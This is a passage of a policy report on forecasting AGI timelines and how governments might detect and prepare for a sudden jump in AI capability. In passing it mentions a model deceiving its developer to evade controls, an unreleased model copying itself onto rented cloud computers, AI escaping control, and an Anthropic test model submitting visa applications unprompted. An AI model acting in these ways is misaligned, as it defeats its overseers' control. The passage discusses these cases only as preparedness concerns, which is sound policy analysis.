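**Expert surveys.** Repeated surveys of people who know the technology show how their opinions are distributed and how they change. The median forecast for when machines would outperform people at every task moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 a year later. But building AI and forecasting it are different skills. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions about AI in which experts' dates looked no different from those of non-experts, or from earlier predictions that had already failed.

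Forecasting contests and sites such as Metaculus combine many people's estimates and score them against what happens. This works well for clear questions that events settle within a year or two. AGI is a vague idea, so the organisers have to define it with a checklist, which is usually easier to satisfy than the idea itself. The dates people forecast are therefore probably too early for AGI in the broader sense.

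**Models of research automation.** Some forecasters simulate how AI systems speed up AI research. Their results can change greatly with the inputs. A 2020 model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which compared computing power with estimates of what the human brain uses, gave a median date of about 2050. Later analyses using newer data in similar models gave dates around 2030.

The AI Futures Project's November update shows how forecasters using such a model can respond to surprising evidence. METR had attributed perhaps 80 percent of Anthropic's roughly twofold speed-up to AI. Lifland and colleagues converted this to an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times, or about 2 to the power of 0.8. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November.

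They then kept only the simulated futures that matched the new figure. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher in those simulations was February 2027. This method is fragile because it relies on a small and unusual group of simulations from a model that had just made a large error. When Lifland and colleagues also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the median date became later. The starting figure is also uncertain, since the low end of METR's range, 1.3 times, would give an AI-driven speed-up of only about 1.2.

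Simpler methods gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. These dates are close together, but several of the methods use data from Anthropic, so one misleading company trend would affect all of those. One method extrapolates what staff say about their own productivity, although METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic in May for relying on a staff survey. Lifland and colleagues wrote that they had published in a hurry and might have made modelling errors, but thought these were very unlikely to change their main conclusions.

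A scenario describes one possible course of events in detail. *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, depicts AI systems that first help with research and later take it over. In the Astral Codex Ten post *Introducing AI 2027*, one of the scenario's co-writers suggested reading it as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning that events had about a one in five chance of moving at least as quickly. Governments can use a scenario like this to work out what they would have to decide and in what order, but not to judge how likely the events are.

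Sarma and colleagues rate these kinds of evidence by how consistent and independent they are. They give high ratings to trends in computing power and investment and to the general shift towards earlier dates, and low ratings to specific dates and forecasts of economic impact.

### Forecasts that were too slow

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what happened. Todd is a member of the institute's panel and had argued in 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030. He had forecast faster progress than most, but several of his forecasts were still too slow.

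| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

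Mathematics surprised people most. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, although mathematicians may need years to confirm it. In 2025, a quarter of the experts on the institute's panel had given AI at least an 81 percent chance of solving one by 2040, while another quarter had given it 30 percent or less.

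The institute itself said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. That is a good reason to move the panel's dates earlier, but it does not show by how much. Most of the errors Todd describes have the same cause. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, and many forecasters assumed it would partly fade. A dozen missed forecasts with one cause are weaker evidence of a lasting bias than a dozen unrelated mistakes.

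Simple extrapolation was closer, but also slightly low. In 2025, Ho and colleagues projected that frontier capability would keep rising at its existing pace. Converted to the Epoch Capabilities Index scale, their projection implies a score of about 164 by September 2026, with a range of 161 to 167. GPT-6 Astra scored 167, the top of that range.

People who follow the evidence closely have also been too cautious. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) argued that AI could fully automate AI research before 2028 mostly if a large breakthrough broke the trend. In Redwood's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, the forecaster admits having wrongly expected AI systems' time horizons to be four times longer on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check than on METR's tasks. They turned out to be about 20 times longer. According to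 thezvi, Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

### Forecasts that were too fast

*AI 2027* predicted faster progress than has occurred. In February 2026 its authors estimated that progress had reached about two thirds of the scenario's pace, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026), and moved their expected date for AGI to between 2029 and 2032. By August they estimated 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace. This is a good record for a scenario meant to be faster than its authors' own median forecast. At a steady 65 percent of the predicted pace, an event predicted for 23 months after publication would take about 35 months, a delay of only about a year.

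However, the overall percentage combines very different results. In February, the speed-up of AI research, which matters most for an intelligence explosion, was at only 17 percent of its predicted level. In November, Lifland and colleagues put it five months ahead of the scenario. Either the speed-up grew very quickly, or at least one of the two measurements was poor, or both.

Forecasters have also changed direction. The Metaculus median for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2030 in 2025, then later again to about 2033 by early 2026. In July, the median for the harder question was October 2032. Kokotajlo's estimate went from about 2027 to about 2030 in late 2025, then moved earlier again. Forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes, but a plan that depended on the most recent forecast would have needed several rewrites within two years.

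Company leaders were also too optimistic, though Todd thinks only slightly. He suggests that if they said something would happen in six months, a good guess was six to 18 months. OpenAI is aiming to have an automated researcher by March 2028, 18 months after September 2026. If Todd's ratio also held over longer periods, it would arrive between March 2028 and March 2031. His rule is a rough impression from a few claims, and nobody knows whether it works for a system that has never existed.

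The *State of AI Report* is unusual in grading its own predictions every year. Of the ten it made in 2025, it counted two as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong.

### Why benchmark forecasts may not predict security effects

A forecast of a model's score on a hacking test predicts what the model can do under fixed conditions. To predict a successful attack on a power grid, a forecaster would also have to know who will get the model, whether those people want to attack, and how quickly the grid's owners repair its flaws. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that a dangerous capability appears by a given date, a 50 percent chance that someone then uses it against the grid, and a 20 percent chance that the attack succeeds. The overall chance is the product of all three, 6 percent, and even a perfect record of predicting benchmark scores helps only with estimating the first.

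The recent record supports this distinction. Forecasters who badly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics and programming were mostly right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output. Kokotajlo foresaw much of AI's development in a 2021 scenario, but he has since acknowledged that AI propaganda has been less effective than he feared.

Forecasters can learn from their errors on benchmarks, which produce new scores every few weeks. They get much less feedback on security effects, because catastrophic attacks are rare and governments may keep smaller ones secret. Sarma and colleagues describe a tournament on threats to human survival in which superforecasters and specialists still disagreed widely about AI after months of structured discussion. With so little feedback, the benchmark errors do not show that forecasters also underestimate the dangers, since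 forecasters could as easily be overestimating them.

### Who makes the forecasts

AI companies have a reason to promise rapid progress. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR published its findings in November, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. OpenAI sets and defines its own targets and announces when it has reached them. The companies' large investments in AI are stronger evidence than their statements because they can lose the money, but they may also be spending out of fear of falling behind.

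Company claims can understate AI progress as well as overstate it. Companies can have reasons to play progress down, since evidence of danger may bring new rules or trigger their own safety commitments. METR found that Anthropic's public risk report from August understated how much the company's progress had accelerated. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

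Researchers who study AI risk have a different interest, because short timelines make their work seem more urgent. Lifland and colleagues predicted a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and called for an industry-wide pause in the same post. People who expect a catastrophe would naturally want a pause, so it is hard to tell whether the forecast led to the call for a pause or the reverse. But the team publishes its methods and reports its errors, and in 2025 it moved its forecast to later dates even though that weakened its case. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but it depends on companies for access to their models and data.

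Critics also have positions to defend. Narayanan and Kapoor have built a newsletter and a research programme around the idea that AI is a normal technology. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, who argues that language models cannot reach human-level intelligence, promotes his own alternative design.

These interests are a reason to discount unsupported claims heavily and checkable evidence much less. A date from a company leader who doesn't define what will happen by then deserves little weight. METR's findings deserve more, though less than if Anthropic had left more of the evidence in. We can't work out the size of an error from a forecaster's interests, so where forecasters have a track record, it is a better guide to how much to discount their claims.

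### Dates with probabilities

A policymaker can use both the 2027 and 2050 forecasts by deciding how much to trust each group and averaging their probabilities accordingly. The table shows this average for AI that outperforms most professionals at non-physical work. It uses a 50 percent chance before 2028 for Lifland and colleagues, which is the middle of their range, and the implied 40 percent chance by 2050 for the panel. The other two inputs, 2 percent for the panel before 2028 and 95 percent for Lifland and colleagues by 2050, are assumptions.

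| Weight on Lifland and colleagues | Chance before 2028 | Chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 46% |
| 25% | 14% | 54% |
| 50% | 26% | 68% |

The chance of such AI before 2028 depends almost entirely on the weight given to the fast forecast. The estimates also assume that nobody slows development down. A one in three chance of a slowdown that ruled out such AI before 2028 would lower the 14 percent in the middle row to about 10 percent.

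On the evidence of late 2026, a roughly 5 to 25 percent chance of AGI before 2028 seems reasonable. The odds by 2050 seem roughly even, and perhaps somewhat better, since the panel has tended to expect progress later than it came. The panel's answers also imply a 20 percent chance that AGI does not arrive this century. Narrower capabilities need their own, earlier ranges. AI that can complete three-month software projects might arrive between late 2027 and 2030 if the trends hold, and AI that finds serious flaws in widely used cryptography already exists.

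## Would governments see a jump coming and respond in time?

Governments could manage without accurate forecasts if they could see a jump begin and still had time to respond, but neither is certain. Companies use new models internally before releasing them, so outsiders probably wouldn't see the first signs. Many responses also take months or years to prepare.

Governments might not see a jump coming, because the clearest evidence may be held inside a company. Anthropic's recent acceleration, for example, showed up clearly only in the company's internal data. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the US government could follow the progress of earlier technologies directly because it helped to fund and develop them. The government has no such role in frontier AI, and companies hold most of the important information about what their models can do.

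### What companies have to report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies mainly to companies that train models with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and earn over $500 million a year. They must publish a safety framework, publish a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about any "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the deadline is 24 hours.

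The law defines an incident narrowly. A stolen model or a loss of control counts only if someone dies or is injured. Other harm counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk, meaning a danger that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A company must also report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

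The encryption weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic found in 2026 would probably not have qualified for mandatory reporting, because nobody was hurt and the models did what their testers wanted. The government learned about one of the year's most important security discoveries because the companies chose to share it.

New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law but shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, about a year and a half after the state legislature passed it.

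Under the European Union's AI Act, a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has used, or will use, more than 10^25 operations in training. This notice can arrive before the model is finished, but it describes the model's size rather than its abilities. The company must also report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for these reports, including two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cyber security breach.

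The largest gap is companies' internal use of their own models. SB 53 partly covers this by requiring large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from such use, normally every three months. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, it grows by about 70 percent over three months. A company could also leave out a sharp acceleration in its AI research, because the law does not treat faster research in itself as a catastrophic risk. The EU's duties mostly concern models that companies put on the market and generally do not cover models used only internally.

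Employees can fill some of these gaps. SB 53 protects certain staff who warn the authorities about catastrophic risks. CSET also wants a secure federal reporting line, with legal protection for people who use it, because ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal acts and many dangerous uses of AI are still legal.

### What voluntary testing adds

*White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the pre-release testing in the June 2026 executive order as voluntary, so a company can decline to give the government the 30 days of access.

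Government testers have no product to sell, and their tests can reveal things that a company's own tests would miss. According to CSET, the US Department of Energy, which has classified knowledge of nuclear weapons, checks Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks. In Britain, AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before release with its cyber filters switched off, which no ordinary customer could have done.

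Governments can test only the models they receive, and a model that a company keeps for its own research may never reach them. CNAS's *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) predicts that voluntary sharing will become less reliable as companies have more to lose by being open. It recommends that the White House's science office prepare a plan now for compulsory testing and information sharing, in case the voluntary system fails.

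The Trump administration seems to accept part of this criticism. According to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the administration's Super Intelligence Force, said in October that developers must notify the government of problems and that officials would not simply wait for companies to vouch for their own work. He suggested that independent auditors could report to company boards, with officials still able to check compliance.

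With full cooperation, the government might get about five months of warning for some cyber threats. It would have 30 days before a model's release and then roughly four months until open-weight models caught up. This assumes that attackers cannot misuse or steal the original model, and that the four-month lag Epoch AI measured on general benchmarks also applies to hacking. If either assumption is wrong, the warning could shrink to 30 days or less.

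### The Medicare case

A reporting deadline starts when a company discovers an incident, which may be long after it happened. In an incident involving OpenAI and Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, the unauthorised access took place in June 2026. OpenAI knew about it in August and reported it to the Australian government on September 10.

The whole delay was therefore 10 to 14 weeks. OpenAI had known for 10 to 40 days of that time, depending on when in August it found out. A 72-hour rule would have removed most of those days, but not the month or more before the discovery, which only better monitoring could have shortened.

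It is also unclear whether a law like California's would have helped Australia. If nobody was injured, the incident might not have met the law's definition, and reporting to a California office does not inform the Australian government. An AI agent can reach systems in any country, so a government may depend on a foreign company to tell it that something went wrong.

### Why risk registers can miss AI

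An early warning helps only if officials have planned for what it describes. Many governments plan with a risk register, which ranks possible emergencies by likelihood and potential harm. Britain bases its register on the National Security Risk Assessment. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, report that this assessment excludes emerging risks that are more than two years away or have a likelihood below one in 100,000 a year.

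The two-year limit probably matters more for AI than the likelihood threshold, because many forecasts put serious AI dangers well above that threshold. Suppose preparing for a new threat takes five years, but the threat enters the assessment only when officials expect it within two. If preparation waits until then, it starts three years late. The limit excludes the threats that take longest to prepare for, though it makes sense for ordinary emergencies, since distant events are hard to predict and money is limited.

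Mengesha and colleagues add that the register treats AI mainly as a long-term influence on other risks, rather than as a possible cause of a sudden emergency. A high ranking would not guarantee the right preparations either. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's register from 2008 to 2020, but the plans did not allow for a disease like COVID-19, which people without symptoms could spread.

### Planning by response capability

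Mengesha and colleagues propose starting from what a government would need to be able to do. For example, officials can work out who would notice if an unreleased model copied itself onto rented cloud computers, which agency would take charge, and whether anyone has the legal power to make the cloud company shut the computers down. They can do this without knowing how likely the event is.

This method, capability-based planning, is already common in defence and civil emergency planning. To apply it to AI, Mengesha and colleagues chose four kinds of threat: AI-assisted cyber attacks, AI-assisted biological attacks, loss of control over an AI system, and the use of AI to concentrate power. For each, they described scenarios that varied on three yes-or-no questions, such as whether the harm was intended, which gives eight combinations. They chose scenarios for variety instead of likelihood.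 Too little variety can bias the resulting plans. US emergency planners once drew up a list of needs from 15 national scenarios, and the list was biased towards terrorism because 12 of the scenarios involved it.

Raters next compare every government capability with every scenario. They decide whether the capability applies, whether officials could deploy it in time without special preparation, and whether anything else could replace it. They then score its effectiveness and side effects. A government can search the results for capabilities that help in many scenarios, or for those that matter most in the worst ones.

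In a small pilot, the abilities to mobilise institutions and to act jointly with other countries ranked highest under most ways of setting priorities, but they seldom ended a crisis by themselves. Mobilising institutions was decisive in only 4 percent of scenarios, compared with 32 percent for containing a deployed AI system.

The scenarios also differed in how many capabilities had no substitute. In some loss-of-control cases, 12 of the 13 had none. If each of those 12 had an independent 95 percent chance of working, the chance that all of them would work is only 54 percent. Biological scenarios usually depended on far fewer capabilities. Governments could also rely more on existing institutions for biological and cyber threats.

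These results are only illustrative. The pilot covered 13 of 65 capabilities, and one or two of its creators rated each. They present the ranking as a demonstration of the method. A larger exercise would need outside experts, including people who run emergency services and know how long it takes to obtain a court order or find a replacement generator.

Britain already has something similar to build on. Its 2026 National Capabilities Assessment examined 23 general response capabilities, and for the first time a separate team tried to find weaknesses in the results.

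### What has changed in the United States since 2024

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examined how the US government might handle three emergencies: an AI system escapes control after speeding up AI research, a foreign state steals a powerful model, and users get around a public model's safeguards to make a biological weapon. The paper noted that the National Preparedness Report, the government's review of its readiness for disasters, did not include AI-related risks.

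Their first scenario now looks less remote. In it, one generation of AI systems makes a company's research two to three times as fast, and the next makes it ten times as fast. Some employees are worried but don't know which official to call. Anthropic's roughly twofold speed-up is close to the first stage of this scenario, but still far from the tenfold speed-up that makes it an emergency.

Wasil and colleagues made ten recommendations, and some now exist in a weaker form. One was to place government inspectors with privileged access inside AI companies, as in nuclear power stations. METR had such access at Anthropic in 2026, but only with the company's permission and without a government's powers. Another was a hotline staffed by AI security experts, and the government is now designing a system for companies to report incidents. They also recommended ways to pass urgent warnings between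 countries, which a new channel with China could provide.

Progress on written plans, regular drills and a clear division of responsibility is harder to find. In November 2025 CNAS was still recommending that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models, lead on AI risks across the government and get enough money to do so. It also recommended preparing contingency plans so that officials could act quickly, and holding regular exercises with AI companies.

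CNAS presented this as a way to avoid both disaster and heavy regulation. It argued that a major AI accident could turn the public against the technology, as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl did with nuclear power, so readiness would also protect innovation. The comparison is plausible, but it supports preparation of any kind and does not show how much is worth the cost.

Exercises are a fairly cheap way to find gaps in a plan before a crisis. Unverified technical claims and pressure to bypass normal procedures both came up in RAND's Day After AGI games. Governments can fix these problems more easily beforehand, by choosing who will check such claims and deciding which shortcuts are lawful. But a game cannot show whether officials would behave the same way under real pressure, or whether the equipment and staff in the plan would be available.

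### Finding experts in a crisis

Most people who could check a claim about a new model work outside government. O'Brien, Williams and colleagues found in *Building AI Surge Capacity* that the federal government has some capable AI security teams, but they are often small and overworked. They describe seven crises that could happen within two to five years, including a cyber attack on critical infrastructure and an unintended military escalation caused by a faulty defence system. Days would matter in such a crisis, but federal hiring typically takes months.

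The government can borrow experts by appointing them as consultants, or by using the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to bring in staff temporarily from universities and certain other organisations. O'Brien and colleagues found that paperwork, security clearances and conflict-of-interest rules slow these methods. Their main proposal is a National AI Reserve Corps, a group of specialists who would get their clearances in advance and could start work when a crisis began. The government could also sign contracts in advance that don't guarantee any work until it asks for help.

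The conflict-of-interest rules are a real difficulty. If one company's agents attacked a power grid, the people who understood those agents best would work for that company. They might know how to stop the attack, but they would also have reasons to play down its cause. Drawing the reserve from several companies, universities and nonprofits would reduce this problem. Its members would still need to keep up with models that change every few months, so a list drawn up once would soon be out of date.

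### Is Europe better prepared?

The EU has stronger legal powers over frontier models than the US federal government, but fewer frontier developers to learn from. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a report from RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, concludes that Europe is underprepared for AGI, which it defines as AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically useful cognitive work. The report finds that AGI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, and doesn't rule out an earlier date.

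One assessment rated Europe poorly on how well its institutions follow frontier AI, how strong its position in the industry is, and how well its policies fit together. European AI companies were 6 to 12 months behind the frontier, and Europe hosted about 5 percent of the world's AI computing infrastructure. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, models that far behind can complete tasks only about a third to an eighth as long as frontier models can.

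Slow policymaking is a bigger obstacle than a lack of political attention. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said in 2025 that officials had once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050 and now expected it in 2026. Negele and colleagues want her to commission a report on AGI preparedness, modelled on Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness. Such a report might help the EU's 27 countries agree on a plan, but Draghi's took about a year to write, and carrying out its recommendations takes much longer.

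The research ended in November 2025. In August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models. This power should give the EU more information than it had when the research ended, but it does not give Europe more chips or engineers.

### What the US government did in 2026

The US government took several steps in 2026, mostly through voluntary agreements and existing agencies. President Trump's National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, signed on June 5, gave the Defense Department and intelligence agencies 120 days to change their purchasing procedures so that they could quickly adopt the most advanced models from several companies. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a review of defence legislation, mentions the memorandum. The memorandum addresses the danger that the government will fall behind in using AI more than the danger that it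 will miss a new threat.

On September 29, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised to monitor their models during training and use, make an internal team responsible for these checks, hire an outside auditor and have an independent board committee review the results. The accord was at first only a page long, but on December 3 officials met the signatories and agreed on dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The internal teams and auditors are due by December 31, 2026, and the companies aim to hold the first board reviews by January 31, 2027.

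The accord could produce useful evidence, especially if auditors see models still in internal use. But each company chooses and pays its own auditor, and the promises are not legally enforceable. An auditor who finds a serious problem will report it to the company's board, and the public terms do not clearly require the board to tell the government.

The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on October 4, has 120 days to report. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) counts from October 15, when the group adopted its charter. The report is due on February 1, 2027, if the period began with the announcement, or February 12 if it began with the charter. If recent trends hold, the length of task that leading models can complete will roughly double while the Force prepares its report.

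The Force has asked the president's science advisers for a report on cyber security, biosecurity and control over AI models. Emil Michael, a defence official and one of the Force's vice chairs, is to build the system for reporting incidents, which should warn the government early about hacks, security breaches and jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's safeguards). The Force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Its leaders told companies that they would not tolerate late notification, but the first official meeting did not cover any new laws or rules.

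That warning depends on what existing law allows. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* reports that the charter calls for recommendations to strengthen federal responses under existing authorities, and that officials expect industry to lead in managing risks. The group can continue beyond 120 days or hand its work to another agency. The Business Times' *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight* adds that the group's report will consider what responsibility the federal government should have for AI, which suggests that this question is still open.

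The Justice Department has more direct powers. On November 5, it announced its own task force to coordinate AI-related investigations and lawsuits and to liaise with the Super Intelligence Force. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes the underlying memorandum. Prosecutors can punish crimes, but usually only after the harm has occurred.

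### The Pentagon's AGI committee

Before any of these steps, Congress had ordered the most explicit preparation for AGI. The defence authorisation act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), the committee must write a policy for systems more advanced than any that exist, including those that approach or achieve AGI, and study how adversaries might use such systems and how to defend against them.

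The committee includes the deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. It was due to be set up by April 1, 2026, and its report to Congress is due by January 31, 2027. But it needs to meet only once every three months, and it has no staff or budget of its own. Basumallik and colleagues warn that its busy members may delegate the work to subordinates who produce a report and postpone the difficult decisions. By June 30 they had found no public sign that the committee existed, though the Pentagon was not required to announce it.

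Another part of the same act shows how slow even ordinary preparation can be. The Pentagon has until June 2027 to finish a standard way of assessing its AI models, and until January 2028 to assess its major systems. The second deadline is two years after the law passed, enough time for task lengths to double six times, a 64-fold increase. The requirement to assess major systems also exempts those that have fewer than 500 users in the department or are used only for research. As with private companies, the fewest people may be checking the newest and most powerful systems.

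The main new international step is an agreement between the United States and China. After a summit in September 2026, the two governments announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, with another exchange due by November. The channel could help prevent a mistaken attack if officials on both sides trust it and know when to use it, but it does not require either country to reveal what its companies have built.

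| Measure | Money | Powers | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| June memorandum on buying AI | No new money, which only Congress can provide | Binding on defence and intelligence agencies | October 3, 2026 |
| White House accord | Companies pay for their own checks | None that a court can enforce | December 31, 2026 and January 31, 2027 |
| Super Intelligence Force | No separate budget announced | Existing powers of its members' agencies | February 2027, with a possible extension |
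| Justice Department task force | No separate budget announced | Existing powers to investigate and prosecute | None announced |
| Pentagon steering committee | No dedicated budget | Can shape Pentagon policy, not company conduct | Report by January 31, 2027 |
| US-China dialogue and channel | None announced | Neither side can compel the other | Next exchange by November 2026 |

None of these measures provides dedicated new funding or gives officials a new power to make companies disclose what their internal models can do. Several reports and reviews are due within a few weeks of one another in early 2027, so the government may soon know more about its weaknesses, but fixing them will take longer.

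### Lead times and warning times

The table below compares lead time with warning time for several tasks. The lead times come mostly from examples in this and earlier sections. The warning times are rough judgements based on cases such as OpenAI's move from High to Critical in cyber security.

| Task | Typical lead time | Likely warning time | Result of waiting for a clear sign |
|---|---|---|---|
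| Hold a crisis exercise and agree who is in charge | Weeks to months | Weeks to months | May be ready in time |
| Bring outside experts into government | Months | Days once a crisis starts | Experts arrive too late |
| Pass a reporting law and bring it into force | A year and a half or more | Weeks to months | Officials miss the first signs |
| Assess the Pentagon's major AI systems | About two years | Months between new frontier models | Assessments cover outdated systems |
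| Repair flaws in critical infrastructure | Months to a decade | Up to about five months | Many systems stay exposed |
| Protect frontier models from state hackers | Years | Possibly none, since theft can stay hidden | A rival may already have a copy |
| Replace vulnerable encryption across government | Four to nine years | Weeks to a few years | Old messages and some systems stay exposed |
| Negotiate a treaty and a way to verify it | Years | Months, or unknown | No agreement in place when it is needed |

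## When should governments act if the timing is unknown?

A government that prepares before it knows whether a jump is coming may spend money on a danger that never appears, or entrench measures that don't work. If it waits for conclusive evidence, that evidence may come too late to protect society. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". It arises because AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess.

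David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described an older version of this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, firms and customers depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. For example, oil companies began selling leaded petrol in the 1920s, and when governments began to restrict it in the 1970s, they had to wait for refineries and car makers to change their designs.

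Collingridge worried mainly that a technology becomes harder to change over time, and Bengio and colleagues worry that people learn about it slowly. A jump would make both problems worse, because AI would advance further while researchers gathered the same amount of evidence. Collingridge advised choosing decisions that are easy to correct later, and several of the strategies for AI follow the same idea.

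### Why waiting for proof can fail

A government that waits for the first sign of danger before preparing goes unprotected for the lead time minus the warning time. If preparations take 24 months and the first sign comes six months before the danger, the gap is 18 months. Waiting for proof makes the gap longer. If the government spends four months confirming the sign before it starts preparing, the gap grows to 22 months.

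A government can narrow this gap without knowing when a jump will come. It can lengthen the warning by testing more models earlier, or shorten the lead time by finishing the slow steps in advance. If passing a law and training staff take 20 of the 24 months, a government that has already done both needs only four months after the sign, which fits within the six months of warning.

The rule shows only that waiting would leave a gap. Whether closing it is worth the money depends on how likely a jump is, how much damage it would do and how much of that damage preparation would prevent.

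### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A government can spend $10 billion on preparation now or in a year. A jump in AI capability would cause $1,000 billion of damage. Preparation would prevent 10 percent of this damage, or $100 billion, but only if it starts before the jump.

Waiting a year can save money in two ways. There is a 20 percent chance that the government learns during the year that it doesn't need the preparation, which saves the whole $10 billion. Otherwise it still spends the money, but a year later, which is worth $0.5 billion at 5 percent interest. The expected saving, in billions of dollars, is

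0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 2.4

If p is the chance of a jump during that year, waiting also has an expected cost of 100 × p. Acting now is better when 100 × p is greater than 2.4, so p has to be above 2.4 percent. In general, acting now is better if

p > C × (u + (1 − u) × i) / B

Here C is the cost of preparing, u is the chance of learning that it is unnecessary, i is the interest rate and B is the damage that early preparation avoids. The table changes one figure at a time.

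| Change to the example | Acting now is better if the yearly chance of a jump is above |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4% |
| Preparation costs $1 billion | 0.24% |
| Preparation costs $100 billion | 24% |
| Early preparation avoids 30% of the damage | 0.8% |
| Early preparation avoids 1% of the damage | 24% |
| The government has no chance of learning that preparation is unnecessary | 0.5% |
| It has a 50% chance of learning this | 5.3% |
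| There is a 30% chance that work done now has to be repeated at full cost | 5.4% |

The effectiveness of a measure matters as much as the size of the danger. A $10 billion programme that prevents only 1 percent of the damage is a poor investment at most plausible probabilities, even if the possible loss is a trillion dollars. The value of waiting depends on what the government expects to learn. If another year of test results would not change its decision, it gains only a year's interest on the unspent money by waiting.

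A 5 to 25 percent chance of AGI before 2028 does not by itself justify acting, because the formula uses the chance of a jump that causes $1,000 billion of damage. If one in ten arrivals of AGI caused that much damage within the year, the relevant chance would be 0.5 to 2.5 percent. The $10 billion programme would then be worth starting now only at the very top of that range. A programme that offered the same protection for $1 billion would be worth starting anywhere in that range.

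The example assumes that preparation works as soon as the government pays for it. If preparation takes three years, a government that starts now is protected by the start of the fourth year, and one that starts a year later is protected by the start of the fifth. Waiting a year therefore matters only if a jump comes in the fourth year, so evidence that no jump will come next year is a weak reason to put off a slow measure.

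### Very small chances of enormous losses

Anyone can reverse the result by assuming a larger loss. If the damage were a million times greater, the threshold would fall from 2.4 percent to about one in 40 million. If human extinction counted as an unlimited loss, any chance of it would justify any amount of spending.

This reasoning can't settle the question by itself, because nobody can tell a chance of one in ten million from one in a billion. With the larger loss, the first would justify acting now and the second waiting. The same reasoning would also give unlimited priority to asteroids, engineered viruses and many other threats. Preparation might itself have a tiny chance of causing a catastrophe, for instance by provoking a war, and an equally speculative calculation would then forbid it. The case for acting early needs probabilities based on some evidence.

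RAND's *The Strategist's Dilemma* instead treats catastrophic and irreversible risk as a limit on which strategies are permissible, not as one more drawback to weigh against benefits. This avoids multiplying tiny probabilities by vast losses. Leaders would still have to decide how likely a catastrophe must be to rule out a strategy, because almost every strategy, including waiting, carries some risk.

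### Planning for the worst

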